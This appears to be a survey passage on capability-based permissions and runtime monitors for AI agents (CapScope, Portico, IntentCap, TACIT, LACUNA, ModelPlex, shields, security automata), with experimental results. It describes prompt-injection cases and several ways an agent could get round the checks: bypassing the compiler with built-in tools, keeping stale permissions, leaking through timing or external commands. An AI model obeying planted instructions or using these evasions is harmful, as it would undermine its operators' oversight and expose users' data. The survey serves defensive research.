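AgentCap checks one call at a time, but a coding agent may need the same files and commands for an hour, and it often divides the work among sub-agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) addresses what each sub-agent should be able to name. In its main example, one sub-agent runs a project's tests and another edits its code. The test output contains a planted instruction to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. A policy shared by both sub-agents has to allow source file edits for the repair, so it also allows the sub-agent running the tests to replace the key. The paper's system, CapScope, gives each sub-agent its own list of readable paths, writable paths and permitted commands, and the sub-agent that runs the tests has no write permission.

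Bouras and colleagues ran 300 trials with the model Qwen3.5-flash. They used five small Python bugs, planted instructions in five kinds of place, and repeated each combination three times under four permission schemes:

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
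| One policy written for the task, shared by all | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, a separate list for each sub-agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of banned actions barely helped because the actions in the planted instructions were normal for a coding project. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 runs and often tried again after a refusal, which probably explains part of the extra time.

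Despite the paper's title, Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor rather than an object-capability system, because the model still names files with strings that the harness looks up in a table. CapScope also needs a sandbox, since a permitted test command can run any code in the project.

A permission can also outlast the reason for granting it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is changing one source file and briefly needs to edit a second. The paper's system, Portico, issues a temporary handle for the second file and cancels it once the tests pass. The handle works much like Redell's caretaker, with the monitor controlling revocation. Only trusted events, such as a test that the monitor itself launched, can end or renew a permission, so the model's claim that it has finished has no effect.

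Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that grants the same permissions at the same moments but never withdraws them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, Portico always refused and the other version always allowed it. In six more cases, a planted instruction told the model Qwen3-Coder 30B to reuse an old permission for a harmful action. All six attacks succeeded without revocation, and none succeeded under Portico. The tests confirm that revocation works as designed, but they can't measure how often real attackers would exploit an old permission.

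Portico's strictness makes agents fail more often at ordinary coding tasks. Across 185 runs, agents completed 161 under Portico and 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, focus on who decides what a permission contains. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named GitHub repository, but hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. Their system, IntentCap, assigns each field of a permission to one of four sources: the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool's definition or data the agent encounters during the task. Only the user's request can supply the repository, while the PDFs can supply the contents of the tables. A language model drafts the permission, and a checker with fixed rules rejects any field whose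 value came from the wrong source.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is good evidence that separating the sources matters. However, the test covers only the checker's decisions on recorded events. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured attack success with a live agent, and they report no live task-completion rate.

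### Choosing the grant

All these systems enforce permissions that someone or something has to choose. If a user asks an agent to "fix the failing tests", nobody may know at the start which files it will need. A narrow grant can stop the work, but widening it may permit the attack. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents limited to their initial permissions completed only 21% of the ordinary coding tasks. Letting them request more raised this to 87%, but only because a written contract for each task already listed the extra permissions they could request. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how much work it took to write these contracts.

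Mellafe Zuvic rejects using a language model at any stage of choosing the grant, including drafting the rules in advance, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rules. Writing the rules without a model is practical for a merchant with a short list of payout accounts, but much less so for a coding agent.

Bouras and colleagues use a model, but it sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code then sets the outer limit on permissions before any agent reads a file's contents, so text planted in a file cannot widen that limit later. The model can still choose the wrong permissions, and in two of the 75 CapScope runs it left out permission to edit the code that needed repair. Planted text can also influence how the main agent divides permissions within the limit. An attacker might also hide an instruction in a file name, but Bouras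 and colleagues did not test this.

Suresh and Gao compared their AgentCap policies with Progent, in which the agent's model writes the rules as it works. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 78.4% of AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent, whose rules often blocked legitimate values that the model had not anticipated. But the comparison favours AgentCap, because the people who wrote its policies had the benchmark's task descriptions.

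CapScope can also ask the user to approve a missing permission, although Bouras and colleagues turned this feature off for their test. Claude Code users paid less attention to such requests the more of them they saw, so frequent requests would offer weak protection.

It may be better to base permissions on choices the user makes anyway. In CapDesk, a desktop environment built in E, picking a file in a dialog box gives the application access to that file. IntentCap similarly bases permissions on the files the user selects and the destinations the user names. This suits the rent payment, where the user names the recipient, but helps less with failing tests, where the user hasn't named any files.

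Some capability researchers doubt that checking each call counts as capability security. In the mailing-list discussion *Relevant to Jas's comments on my idea for AI agent safety*, Karp (2026) proposed a proxy that holds an agent's secrets and signs only requests that satisfy the user's policy. Jasvir Nagra objected that safety in a capability system comes from what the agent was granted, not from a later attempt to infer what a message will do. Nagra compared such checks to web filters that search for suspicious text and fail as attackers find new ways to disguise it. AgentCap is less exposed to this problem than a text filter because it checks where a value came from, not whether it looks malicious.

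Ben Laurie, one of Capsicum's designers, pointed out that an agent might send out information extracted from a confidential document without sending the document itself. Karp replied that the proxy can act as a caretaker for the agent's permissions, but acknowledged that controlling data is harder once the agent has it. TACIT tries to prevent such leaks by having a compiler check the agent's code.

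## TACIT: capabilities tracked by a type system

The leak that Ben Laurie described can consist entirely of permitted steps. An agent reads a confidential file and then passes the contents to its cloud-hosted model, and any reasonable sandbox allows both. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a system that tries to catch such leaks by checking the agent's code before it runs. TACIT comes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne where Martin Odersky designed the programming language Scala.

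### Programs instead of tool calls

An agent connected to TACIT writes a short Scala program and submits it through a tool that compiles and runs it, instead of making a separate tool call for each operation. The program might read twenty files, compare them and write a report in one step. The compiler checks the program's types before anything runs. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again.

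A value's type is the kind of value it is, such as a number or text. Compilers use types to reject programs that make mistakes such as dividing text by a number. Capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, adds to each type a list of the capabilities that the value can use.

The program can reach files, the network and other software only through TACIT's library. This helps only if the agent has no other way to act, so the project's documentation (lampepfl, *TACIT*) recommends turning off the agent's built-in tools for files, shell commands and web access. An agent that kept these tools could bypass the compiler, and TACIT would no longer have complete mediation.

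### Capture sets

A capability in Scala is an ordinary object, as it is in E. Suppose `f` is a capability for a file. A program can define a small function that takes some text and writes it to that file:

`(s: String) => f.write(s)`

Programmers call this a closure, because the function carries `f` with it wherever it goes. Without capture checking, its type would say only that it takes text and returns nothing useful, which Scala calls `Unit`. With capture checking, its type is:

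`String ->{f} Unit`

The braces contain the capture set, which lists every capability the function might use. The compiler usually infers this set from the code. The set may include capabilities the function doesn't use, but it should never omit one it might use. A function whose type has no braces, such as `String -> Unit`, has an empty capture set. It is pure, meaning it can compute a result from its input but cannot write to a file, print or contact the network.

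The compiler accepts a function only if its capture set fits within the declared one. In an example from *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026), a program declares that a task may use only the network. The compiler rejects a task that reads a secret file and sends it, because the task also captures the file system.

A library author can therefore require one part of a program to be pure while the rest reads files and prints results. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity. Older capability languages such as E control access only while a program runs, so their function types cannot express this requirement. The object-capability model also forbids global capabilities, but tracking capabilities in types makes them safe because they appear in the type of any function that uses them.

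### The Classified wrapper

TACIT uses local purity to protect secrets. The operator marks certain files as classified. When a program reads one, it receives a `Classified[String]`, an object that contains the text but gives the agent no way to take it out. The program can work on the text with the object's `map` method:

`def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]`

This method takes a function, applies it to the hidden value and puts the result in a new wrapper. The thin arrow means the function must be pure. The agent can count the words in a secret document or extract a date from it, but the answer stays wrapped. Converting the wrapper to text gives only `Classified(****)`.

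In one test run, an agent read a secret GitHub key and tried to print it from inside `map`. Printing requires a capability, so the function was not pure and the compiler rejected the whole program.

The wrapper keeps data secret but does not protect it from changes. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of a later version of the documentation, an agent can wrap any text and write it to a classified file. It could, for instance, replace the file that lists who may log in to the computer. Writing to classified files is on by default, but operators can turn it off.

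### A permission that ends with its block

To use files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with the name of a folder and a block of code. The library creates a capability for that folder, and the capability is valid only inside the block.

An agent might try to keep its access by returning a closure that reads a file later. The compiler rejects this program because the closure's type would have to list the file-system capability, and the type of the block's result cannot refer to something that exists only inside the block. One agent in the tests broke this rule by trying to return a list of file handles. Redell's caretaker leaves the holder with a reference that stops working, whereas TACIT prevents any usable reference from leaving the block.

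The library checks that each path is inside the requested folder while the program runs, because the compiler treats folder names as plain text and does not check them. The agent chooses the folder it requests, so this check limits a hostile agent only if someone else sets an outer boundary. In the later version, operators can list the permitted folders, commands and network hosts. If they list no folders, TACIT confines the agent to the folder in which its server started. If they list no hosts, the agent is limited only by the list it writes.

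### Safe mode

Full Scala has features that can make the compiler lose track of a capability. An unchecked cast, for example, tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, so an agent could use one to pass off a file-writing closure as a pure function. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language for agent-written code. This version bans unchecked casts, annotations that turn off checks, and reflection, which lets a program look up and call code by name as it runs.

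Safe mode also restricts agents to calling library code that was itself compiled in safe mode or is marked `@assumeSafe`. The Scala documentation gives the example of an email function that asks the user for confirmation before sending. The agent can call this function but not the underlying mailer. The compiler does not check that marked code is harmless, so the agent's users must rely on the programmer's judgment. Agents cannot use the mark in their own programs.

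TACIT still allows exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) because almost any operation can cause one. A hostile function could put a secret in an error message, so TACIT catches exceptions as the program runs and turns them into ordinary values, which it can keep wrapped.

All of this is new. Scala 3.8.3 introduced safe mode as an experimental feature, according to Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* In March 2026, lampepfl still used a filter that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, which is close to the kind of check Jasvir Nagra criticised. The later version keeps the filter and can add enforcement by the compiler.

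### Summarizing a secret contract

Suppose a company's agent runs on a cloud-hosted model, and an employee asks for a summary of a lease that the cloud provider must not see. The model could write this program:

```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/legal") {
  val lease = readClassified("/legal/secret/lease.txt")
  chat("List the tenant's main duties.", lease)
}
println(summary)
```

1. `readClassified` returns the lease in a wrapper.
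2. `chat` sends the text to a second model that the company trusts, such as one on its own hardware. This model has no tools and should keep no memory of earlier requests. Its answer comes back wrapped.
3. The wrapped summary can leave the block because it is data and contains no capability.
4. `println` writes to two output channels. The normal channel goes back to the cloud model and shows `Classified(****)`. The secure channel goes to the employee's screen and shows the summary.

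The cloud model has organised the work without receiving any of the lease's text. If the employee then asks how long the summary is, the model can write `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result. This shows the employee the number but again returns only the mask to the model.

Suppose the lease also contains a planted instruction to email the lease to a stranger. The local model reads the instruction, but the cloud model never does. Because the local model can only return text, the attacker can at most distort the summary. Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023, and TACIT adds a compiler that enforces it.

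The drawback is that the cloud model cannot act on the lease's contents. If the employee wants an email sent to a lawyer whenever the rent has gone up, the program can compare the two rents inside `map`, but it cannot send the email from there. Someone would have to add a trusted function to do that. *Safe Scala*, an introduction by VirtusLab, a company that works on the language, notes more generally that agents are useful because they can read files and emails, so classifying too much makes them far less useful.

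The later version of TACIT relaxes the restriction by letting a program send classified data to an approved web host, with the reply coming back wrapped. An agent can therefore log in to a service with a password it cannot see, but security now depends on the list of approved hosts. Under the documented rules, if an operator sets no list, a hostile agent could choose where the data goes. Data sent to an approved host could still reach an attacker who has an account there, as in the attack on Claude Cowork.

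### Safety tests

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions. Some of the instructions were simple notes in code comments, while others imitated system messages or included ready-made code for reading the secrets. In another 11 cases, the user's own request was malicious. The user asked for the secrets directly in five of these and used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency, in the other six.

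Each of the two models went through all 131 cases twice, once with the secrets in the Classified wrapper and once with them as plain text. The table shows how often a secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Type of case | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted instruction | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious request | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
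| MiniMax M2.5 | Planted instruction | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious request | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

With the wrapper, both models kept the secrets in 100% of cases. Without it, Sonnet kept them in 98.5% and MiniMax in 91.6%. Ten of the 13 leaks came from the 11 malicious requests, and Sonnet resisted every planted instruction even without the wrapper. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how much TACIT helps against prompt injection. The better reason to expect protection is that the compiler applies the same rule whichever model writes the code.

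Sonnet and MiniMax both completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax's rose from 88.3% to 90.0%. Odersky and colleagues suspect Sonnet's large gap is an artefact of their set-up. Sonnet often ran out of time or steps, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also adapted the four standard sets of tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Suresh and Gao used for AgentCap. None of 963 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded against o4-mini-high. That attack planted a recommendation for a different hotel in a hotel review. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker. Quoting the reviews didn't violate TACIT's policy, which allowed the user to see public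 reviews.

This test didn't include an unprotected agent, so we can't tell how many of the attacks would have failed anyway. It also seems to depend less on local purity than the first test. The published function for sending money requires no capability, and the agent is told that any effects inside `map` happen immediately. The protection probably came mostly from keeping planted text away from the main model.

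TACIT completed 40.0% to 68.6% of tasks, depending on the model and task set. Odersky and colleagues call these results comparable to those of CaMeL, a defence that tracks labels on data as a program runs, but the gaps are sometimes large. On office tasks with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% and CaMeL 81.4%.

### The cost of writing typed code

Models have seen little Scala with capture checking in their training data, so requiring it could make agents worse at their jobs. Odersky and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved:

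| Test | Model | Ordinary tool calls | Scala programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, shop | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, shop | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, shop | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

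Scala programs did slightly better on customer service tasks, perhaps because the types and error messages gave the models clearer information. The agent solved five fewer problems on SWE-bench Lite. Odersky and colleagues suggest that general coding relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

On τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs had to be retried, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Those programs needed fewer than 1.4 retries on average. Some of the errors were unrelated to security. For example, agents often forgot that a dollar sign has a special meaning in some Scala strings. Checking a typical program takes less than a second, so most of the time for a retry is spent by the model writing a new program.

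These results show whether writing Scala hurts the agent's performance, but not whether working with hidden data does. The functions in the customer-service test returned ordinary values, so the agent could read every order and reservation.

### LACUNA: programs with holes

The same research group built a second system, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), with a less favourable result. LACUNA lets the model write parts of the program that runs the agent, whereas in TACIT that program is a separate harness. A programmer leaves a hole in a program by writing, for example, `agent[Int]("count the overdue invoices")` where a whole number should go. When the program reaches the hole, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if the programmer had written it there, so the code can use only the variables and capabilities available at that point. The code can also contain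 further holes, which is how an agent divides work among sub-agents.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number, but it writes code that subtracts 50 and returns a sentence. Python would carry out the subtraction before detecting the mistake. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. The check does not help with code that passes it and then fails halfway through, for instance because a server is down.

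LACUNA also makes the Classified wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the cloud model has to write the function for `map` without access to the secret text. In LACUNA, that function can contain a hole for the trusted local model to fill. The local model reads the text and writes code to suit it, and the compiler still requires the code to be pure.

*LACUNA* reports solving fewer τ²-bench tasks than ordinary tool calling, although its abstract describes the result as on par with an ordinary agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks and ordinary tool calling solved 90.0%. On the shop tasks, the figures were 58.8% and 80.9%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did poorly either way, solving 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls.

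The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code that DeepSeek wrote for the shop tasks and 89% of the code that Gemini wrote for telecom tasks. The rejected code did no harm, but the agent made no progress until it wrote code the compiler accepted. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used small, cheap models and ran each task once, so stronger models may well do better. The tests of TACIT and LACUNA used different models and settings, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the holes.

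In the AgentDojo tests, seven of 949 attacks succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler cannot stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability that the task needs.

### What the guarantee depends on

TACIT's trusted computing base includes the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the software that runs the compiled program and the local model. The seL4 team worked hard to remove the compiler from its trusted computing base, whereas TACIT relies on the compiler for its main check. Machine-checked proofs show that the basic rules of capture checking are sound, but they cover a small mathematical version of the language, not the compiler's code. Odersky and colleagues note that safe mode still needs its own proof. The Scala documentation describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable".

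Pham and colleagues found a mistake in how capture checking treated `Try`, a standard part of Scala that catches an exception and stores it. Its type marked the stored result as pure, even though opening the result can throw the exception again. They corrected the type and used the proof assistant Lean to prove the new rules sound for a small core language. The mistake affected permission to throw exceptions, not access to files or the network, but TACIT's protection of secrets depends on types marking purity correctly.

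The compiler also cannot check whether the local model is really local. The library's author vouches for `chat`, and the operator supplies the server's address. If the operator enters a cloud provider's address, the secrets will go to that provider.

The type system can't prevent some leaks. A function inside `map` can take longer when a secret has a certain property, and the cloud model might learn one bit of the secret from the delay. External commands are a bigger gap, because Scala's types don't control what another program does once TACIT starts it. An agent with permission to run Python could use it to open files or contact the network. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a short list of specific commands and also using an ordinary sandbox.

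TACIT also does not check whether the agent's answer or choice of action is right. In the AgentDojo banking tasks, the recipient's account number is plain text, so types cannot distinguish a proper rent payment from a diverted one, just as AgentCap's scoping alone could not.

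## ModelPlex: a monitor derived from a proof about a moving vehicle

A runtime monitor checks a program as it runs, so it can use facts that are unavailable when the program is compiled, such as a car's distance from the obstacle ahead. Since the 1990s, engineers have put monitors around aircraft, train and robot controllers that they could not verify. ModelPlex goes further by deriving the monitor from a mathematical proof.

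### The Simplex architecture

Simplex combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch that gives control to the simple one when the untrusted one is about to make the system unsafe.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast program through a verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The component then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, whether the untrusted sorter is a program or a person.

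Flight control is harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. The switch therefore checks whether the trusted controller could still stabilise the aircraft after the command. In Sha's real-world example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and the backup uses control rules from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can stabilise.

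For this to work, the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the switch or the trusted controller, much as Anderson required of a reference monitor. The trusted controller must also run in time and keep working despite the expected faults. Engineers still have to find the right switching rule.

### Proving that a car can stop

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the rule from a proof. They describe both the controller and the physics in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The statement to prove has this form:

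initial condition → [(control; physics)*] safe

It means that if the initial condition holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds of control followed by physics. The modelled controller lists the permitted choices without picking one, so one proof covers every controller that makes only those choices.

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. At least once every e seconds, the controller chooses to brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A. Braking to a stop takes v²/(2B) metres. Before accelerating, the car needs enough room to accelerate for the whole period and only then brake. It would travel ev + Ae²/2 metres while accelerating and reach a speed of v + Ae, so the condition is:

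d ≥ ev + Ae²/2 + (v + Ae)²/(2B)

This rearranges to:

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

At 20 m/s, with B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the car needs about 42.8 metres. Braking from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, and the delay and the speed gained during it account for the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses an equivalent condition for cruise control, with distance and speed measured relative to the car in front.

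The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that remains true after every round. Here the invariant is d ≥ v²/(2B), which means the car still has room to stop. The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because the initial condition requires it.
2. If the invariant holds before a round, it holds afterwards. Braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, and the car may accelerate only when the condition above leaves enough room.
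3. Whenever the invariant holds, d is at least zero, so the car has not gone through the obstacle.

A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks such proofs by machine.

### From the proof to a monitor

The proof describes a model, but the real controller may have bugs and the brakes may be worn. ModelPlex therefore turns the model into tests that run in the car.

Testing for a collision is too late, and Mitsch and Platzer point out that testing the invariant is too. Suppose the untrusted controller accelerates when the car is 42 metres from the obstacle and the invariant still holds. A tenth of a second later, the car has 39.99 metres left and needs 40.8 to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it will hit the obstacle at almost 3 m/s, so the monitor has to block the acceleration.

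ModelPlex instead checks whether the model could have produced the change between two successive measurements. Checking this directly would mean solving differential equations and searching through possible choices while the car is moving, so the theorem prover does that work in advance. It derives an arithmetic test and proves that whenever the test passes, the model could have produced the change. The car's computer only has to fill in the measured numbers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) says that if the test passes, the new state "inherits the safety proof".

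ModelPlex generates three kinds of monitor. The controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect, so in the example it allows acceleration at 43 metres and substitutes braking at 42. The model monitor compares the measured motion with the modelled motion and can detect a failing brake or a late decision. The car may already be in danger by the time this happens, so the prediction monitor checks in advance whether a decision would still be safe if the motion differed from the model by up to a set amount.

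Mitsch and Platzer stress that no guarantee is possible without a limit on this difference. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car that accelerates with 43 metres left, as the monitor allows, will need about 53 metres to stop. A designer who expects such weak braking has to include it in the model, which then requires the car to keep a greater distance.

Mitsch and Platzer tested the method on five existing models, including cruise control, a European train control system and a ground robot. The safety proofs ranged from 38 steps for a water tank to 3,350 for the robot. Their newer software generates the controller and model monitors automatically, but people still have to write the model and often supply the invariant.

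### VeriPhy: from the model to machine code

The proof uses exact real numbers, while a processor rounds them, and a compiler might introduce an error of its own. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, connect the model to the machine code through a chain of proofs:

1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe, and a separately verified proof checker rechecks the proof.
2. VeriPhy generates a sandbox around the untrusted controller. The sandbox checks each decision, substitutes a proven fallback if the check fails, and then checks that the surroundings behaved as the model expects.
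3. The sandbox stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit whole numbers. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown, and the sandbox treats "unknown" as a failure.
4. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, produces the machine code.

The trusted computing base still includes the cores of two other theorem provers, the software that solves arithmetic problems, a small parser, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the untrusted controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory, the kind of isolation seL4 provides.

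A test of VeriPhy used a small robot that drove towards an obstacle from 75 centimetres away. A deliberately faulty controller jumped to the maximum speed of 25 cm/s near the obstacle. The sandbox took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

In simulations, the monitor also detected a malicious obstacle and large sensor errors, and the sandbox switched to its fallback of stopping the vehicle. No proof covers the fallback in these cases because the surroundings violate the model's assumptions, so stopping is only a best effort.

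### Early work on learning controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. In 2017 and 2018, two groups used monitors to prevent dangerous actions. Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they involved small learned controllers in simple simulations.

Fulton and Platzer used ModelPlex. As long as the measured motion matched the model, the learner could choose only verified actions. When the motion did not match, the learner could choose any action, because the proof no longer showed which ones were safe. In their main test, one simulated car had to follow another. The table shows how many of the 12,848 starting states led to each outcome after 100,000 training steps:

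| Method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Learning with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The theorem predicts that the monitored car won't crash, but the car still fell behind the one it was following from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that this happened less often with their method than with ordinary learning, but their figures show the opposite. Ordinary learning hardly improved with training, so it was a weak comparison. When they randomly shifted the cars' positions 5% of the time, which made the model inaccurate, three to seven starting states led to a crash with the monitored learner, compared with more than 10,500 with the ordinary learner.

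In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a monitor, which they call a shield, from a simplified model with a finite number of states. They treat the problem as a game in which the controller responds to an environment that can do anything the model allows. An algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in those states.

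For example, a water tank holds 100 litres. Opening its valve lets in up to two litres per second, and the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another six could flow in before the valve can close. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model.

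A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. Replacing actions also works for a controller that has finished training and was not designed for a shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid puzzles, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without affecting performance. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that a shield needs a model of which actions are unsafe, and argue that this is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

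### Later developments

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists a follow-up to VeriPhy for robots that follow a series of waypoints. *Slow Down, Move Over* applies the same logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, and derives controllers that inherit the rules' verified safety.

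The works cited in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include shields for several agents at once, for uncertain outcomes and for incomplete observations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model from a simulated grid world, such as a slippery cliff beside lava, so the user doesn't have to write it. The software then computes the shield once, before training. This is possible because the simulator already defines what every move can do, but an AI agent's email account comes with no such simulator.

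### What carries over to software agents

The basic arrangement also applies to AI agents. The language model is the untrusted controller, a tool call is its command, and the harness can contain the switch. The shop's refund service already works this way, with refusal as its fallback. Software has some advantages over cars, since a monitor can read a file without sensor error and an email can usually wait while a check runs.

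A coding agent's harness could also check whether recovery is still possible, with an intact backup serving the same purpose as enough braking distance. The harness could allow any edit to the project as long as a recent backup exists that the agent cannot touch, and restore the backup if something goes wrong. This would protect the files, but not a password that the agent had already sent to someone.

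The physical model is much harder to replace. Engineers agree on how brakes slow a car, and five numbers are enough to decide whether it may accelerate, but no agreed equation describes an email account or a codebase. Whether an agent may safely forward a contract depends on what the contract says, who receives it and what that person will do with it. A designer can model only part of the agent's environment, such as what a single tool can do.

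An AI agent also has a much wider choice of actions. The simulated car chose among eight headings, so a shield could check each one. A shell command can be almost any text, and its effect may depend on programs that the monitor does not model.

Agents also often lack a safe fallback. A car can usually brake, and blocking an email is usually harmless. But suppose a user asks an agent to move a flight to a later date. The agent cancels the old ticket, and the monitor then blocks the purchase of a new one because it costs more than the policy allows, which leaves the user with no flight if the agent stops there. A monitor that looked ahead, as a shield does, would block the cancellation until the agent had secured a new ticket. It would need a model of the airline's fares, seat availability and cancellation rules to do this.

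## Cedar and Dogwood: policies checked at a gateway

A company without a model of the airline can still write rules about the calls its agent makes, such as "do not buy tickets above £500". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that checks such rules at a gateway between an agent and its tools. Fred Schneider worked out in 2000 what this kind of check can enforce.

### The limits of watching and stopping

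Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe a program's steps and can intervene only by stopping it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. For example, it cannot make an agent eventually answer every customer, because stopping the agent would leave the remaining customers without a reply.

In Schneider's definition, the monitor also has information only about the steps it has observed, not about what the program might do next or could have done instead, so it can't enforce some secrecy rules. For example, whether an email reveals a salary can depend on whether the agent would have written a different email if the salary had been different, which a single run doesn't show. The monitor can instead enforce a cruder rule, such as "send nothing outside the company after opening the payroll file".

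Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, and each action either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. The payroll rule needs three states:

| Current state | Agent opens payroll file | Agent emails a colleague | Agent emails an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payroll unopened | Go to 2 | Stay in 1 | Stay in 1 |
| 2. Payroll opened | Stay in 2 | Stay in 2 | Go to 3 |
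| 3. Stopped | – | – | – |

The monitor computes the next state before the action takes effect, so an email that leads to state 3 never goes out. It stores only the current state, however long the agent has run. But it also blocks an outside email about the office party, because it tracks actions rather than data. Labels that follow the data can allow finer distinctions.

A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties. If an agent must issue each refund within 24 hours, a violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) therefore refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

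*Edit Automata* also lets the monitor suppress one action while the program continues, and insert actions of its own. The monitor can therefore enforce some properties that are not safety properties. In the flight example, suppose the rule is that a finished task must not leave the customer without a ticket. Cancelling the old ticket breaks the rule if the agent stops there, but not if it then buys a new one. An edit automaton could hold back the cancellation and send it once the purchase goes through. This works only if the agent can continue without the airline's reply to the cancellation.

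### Cedar at the gateway

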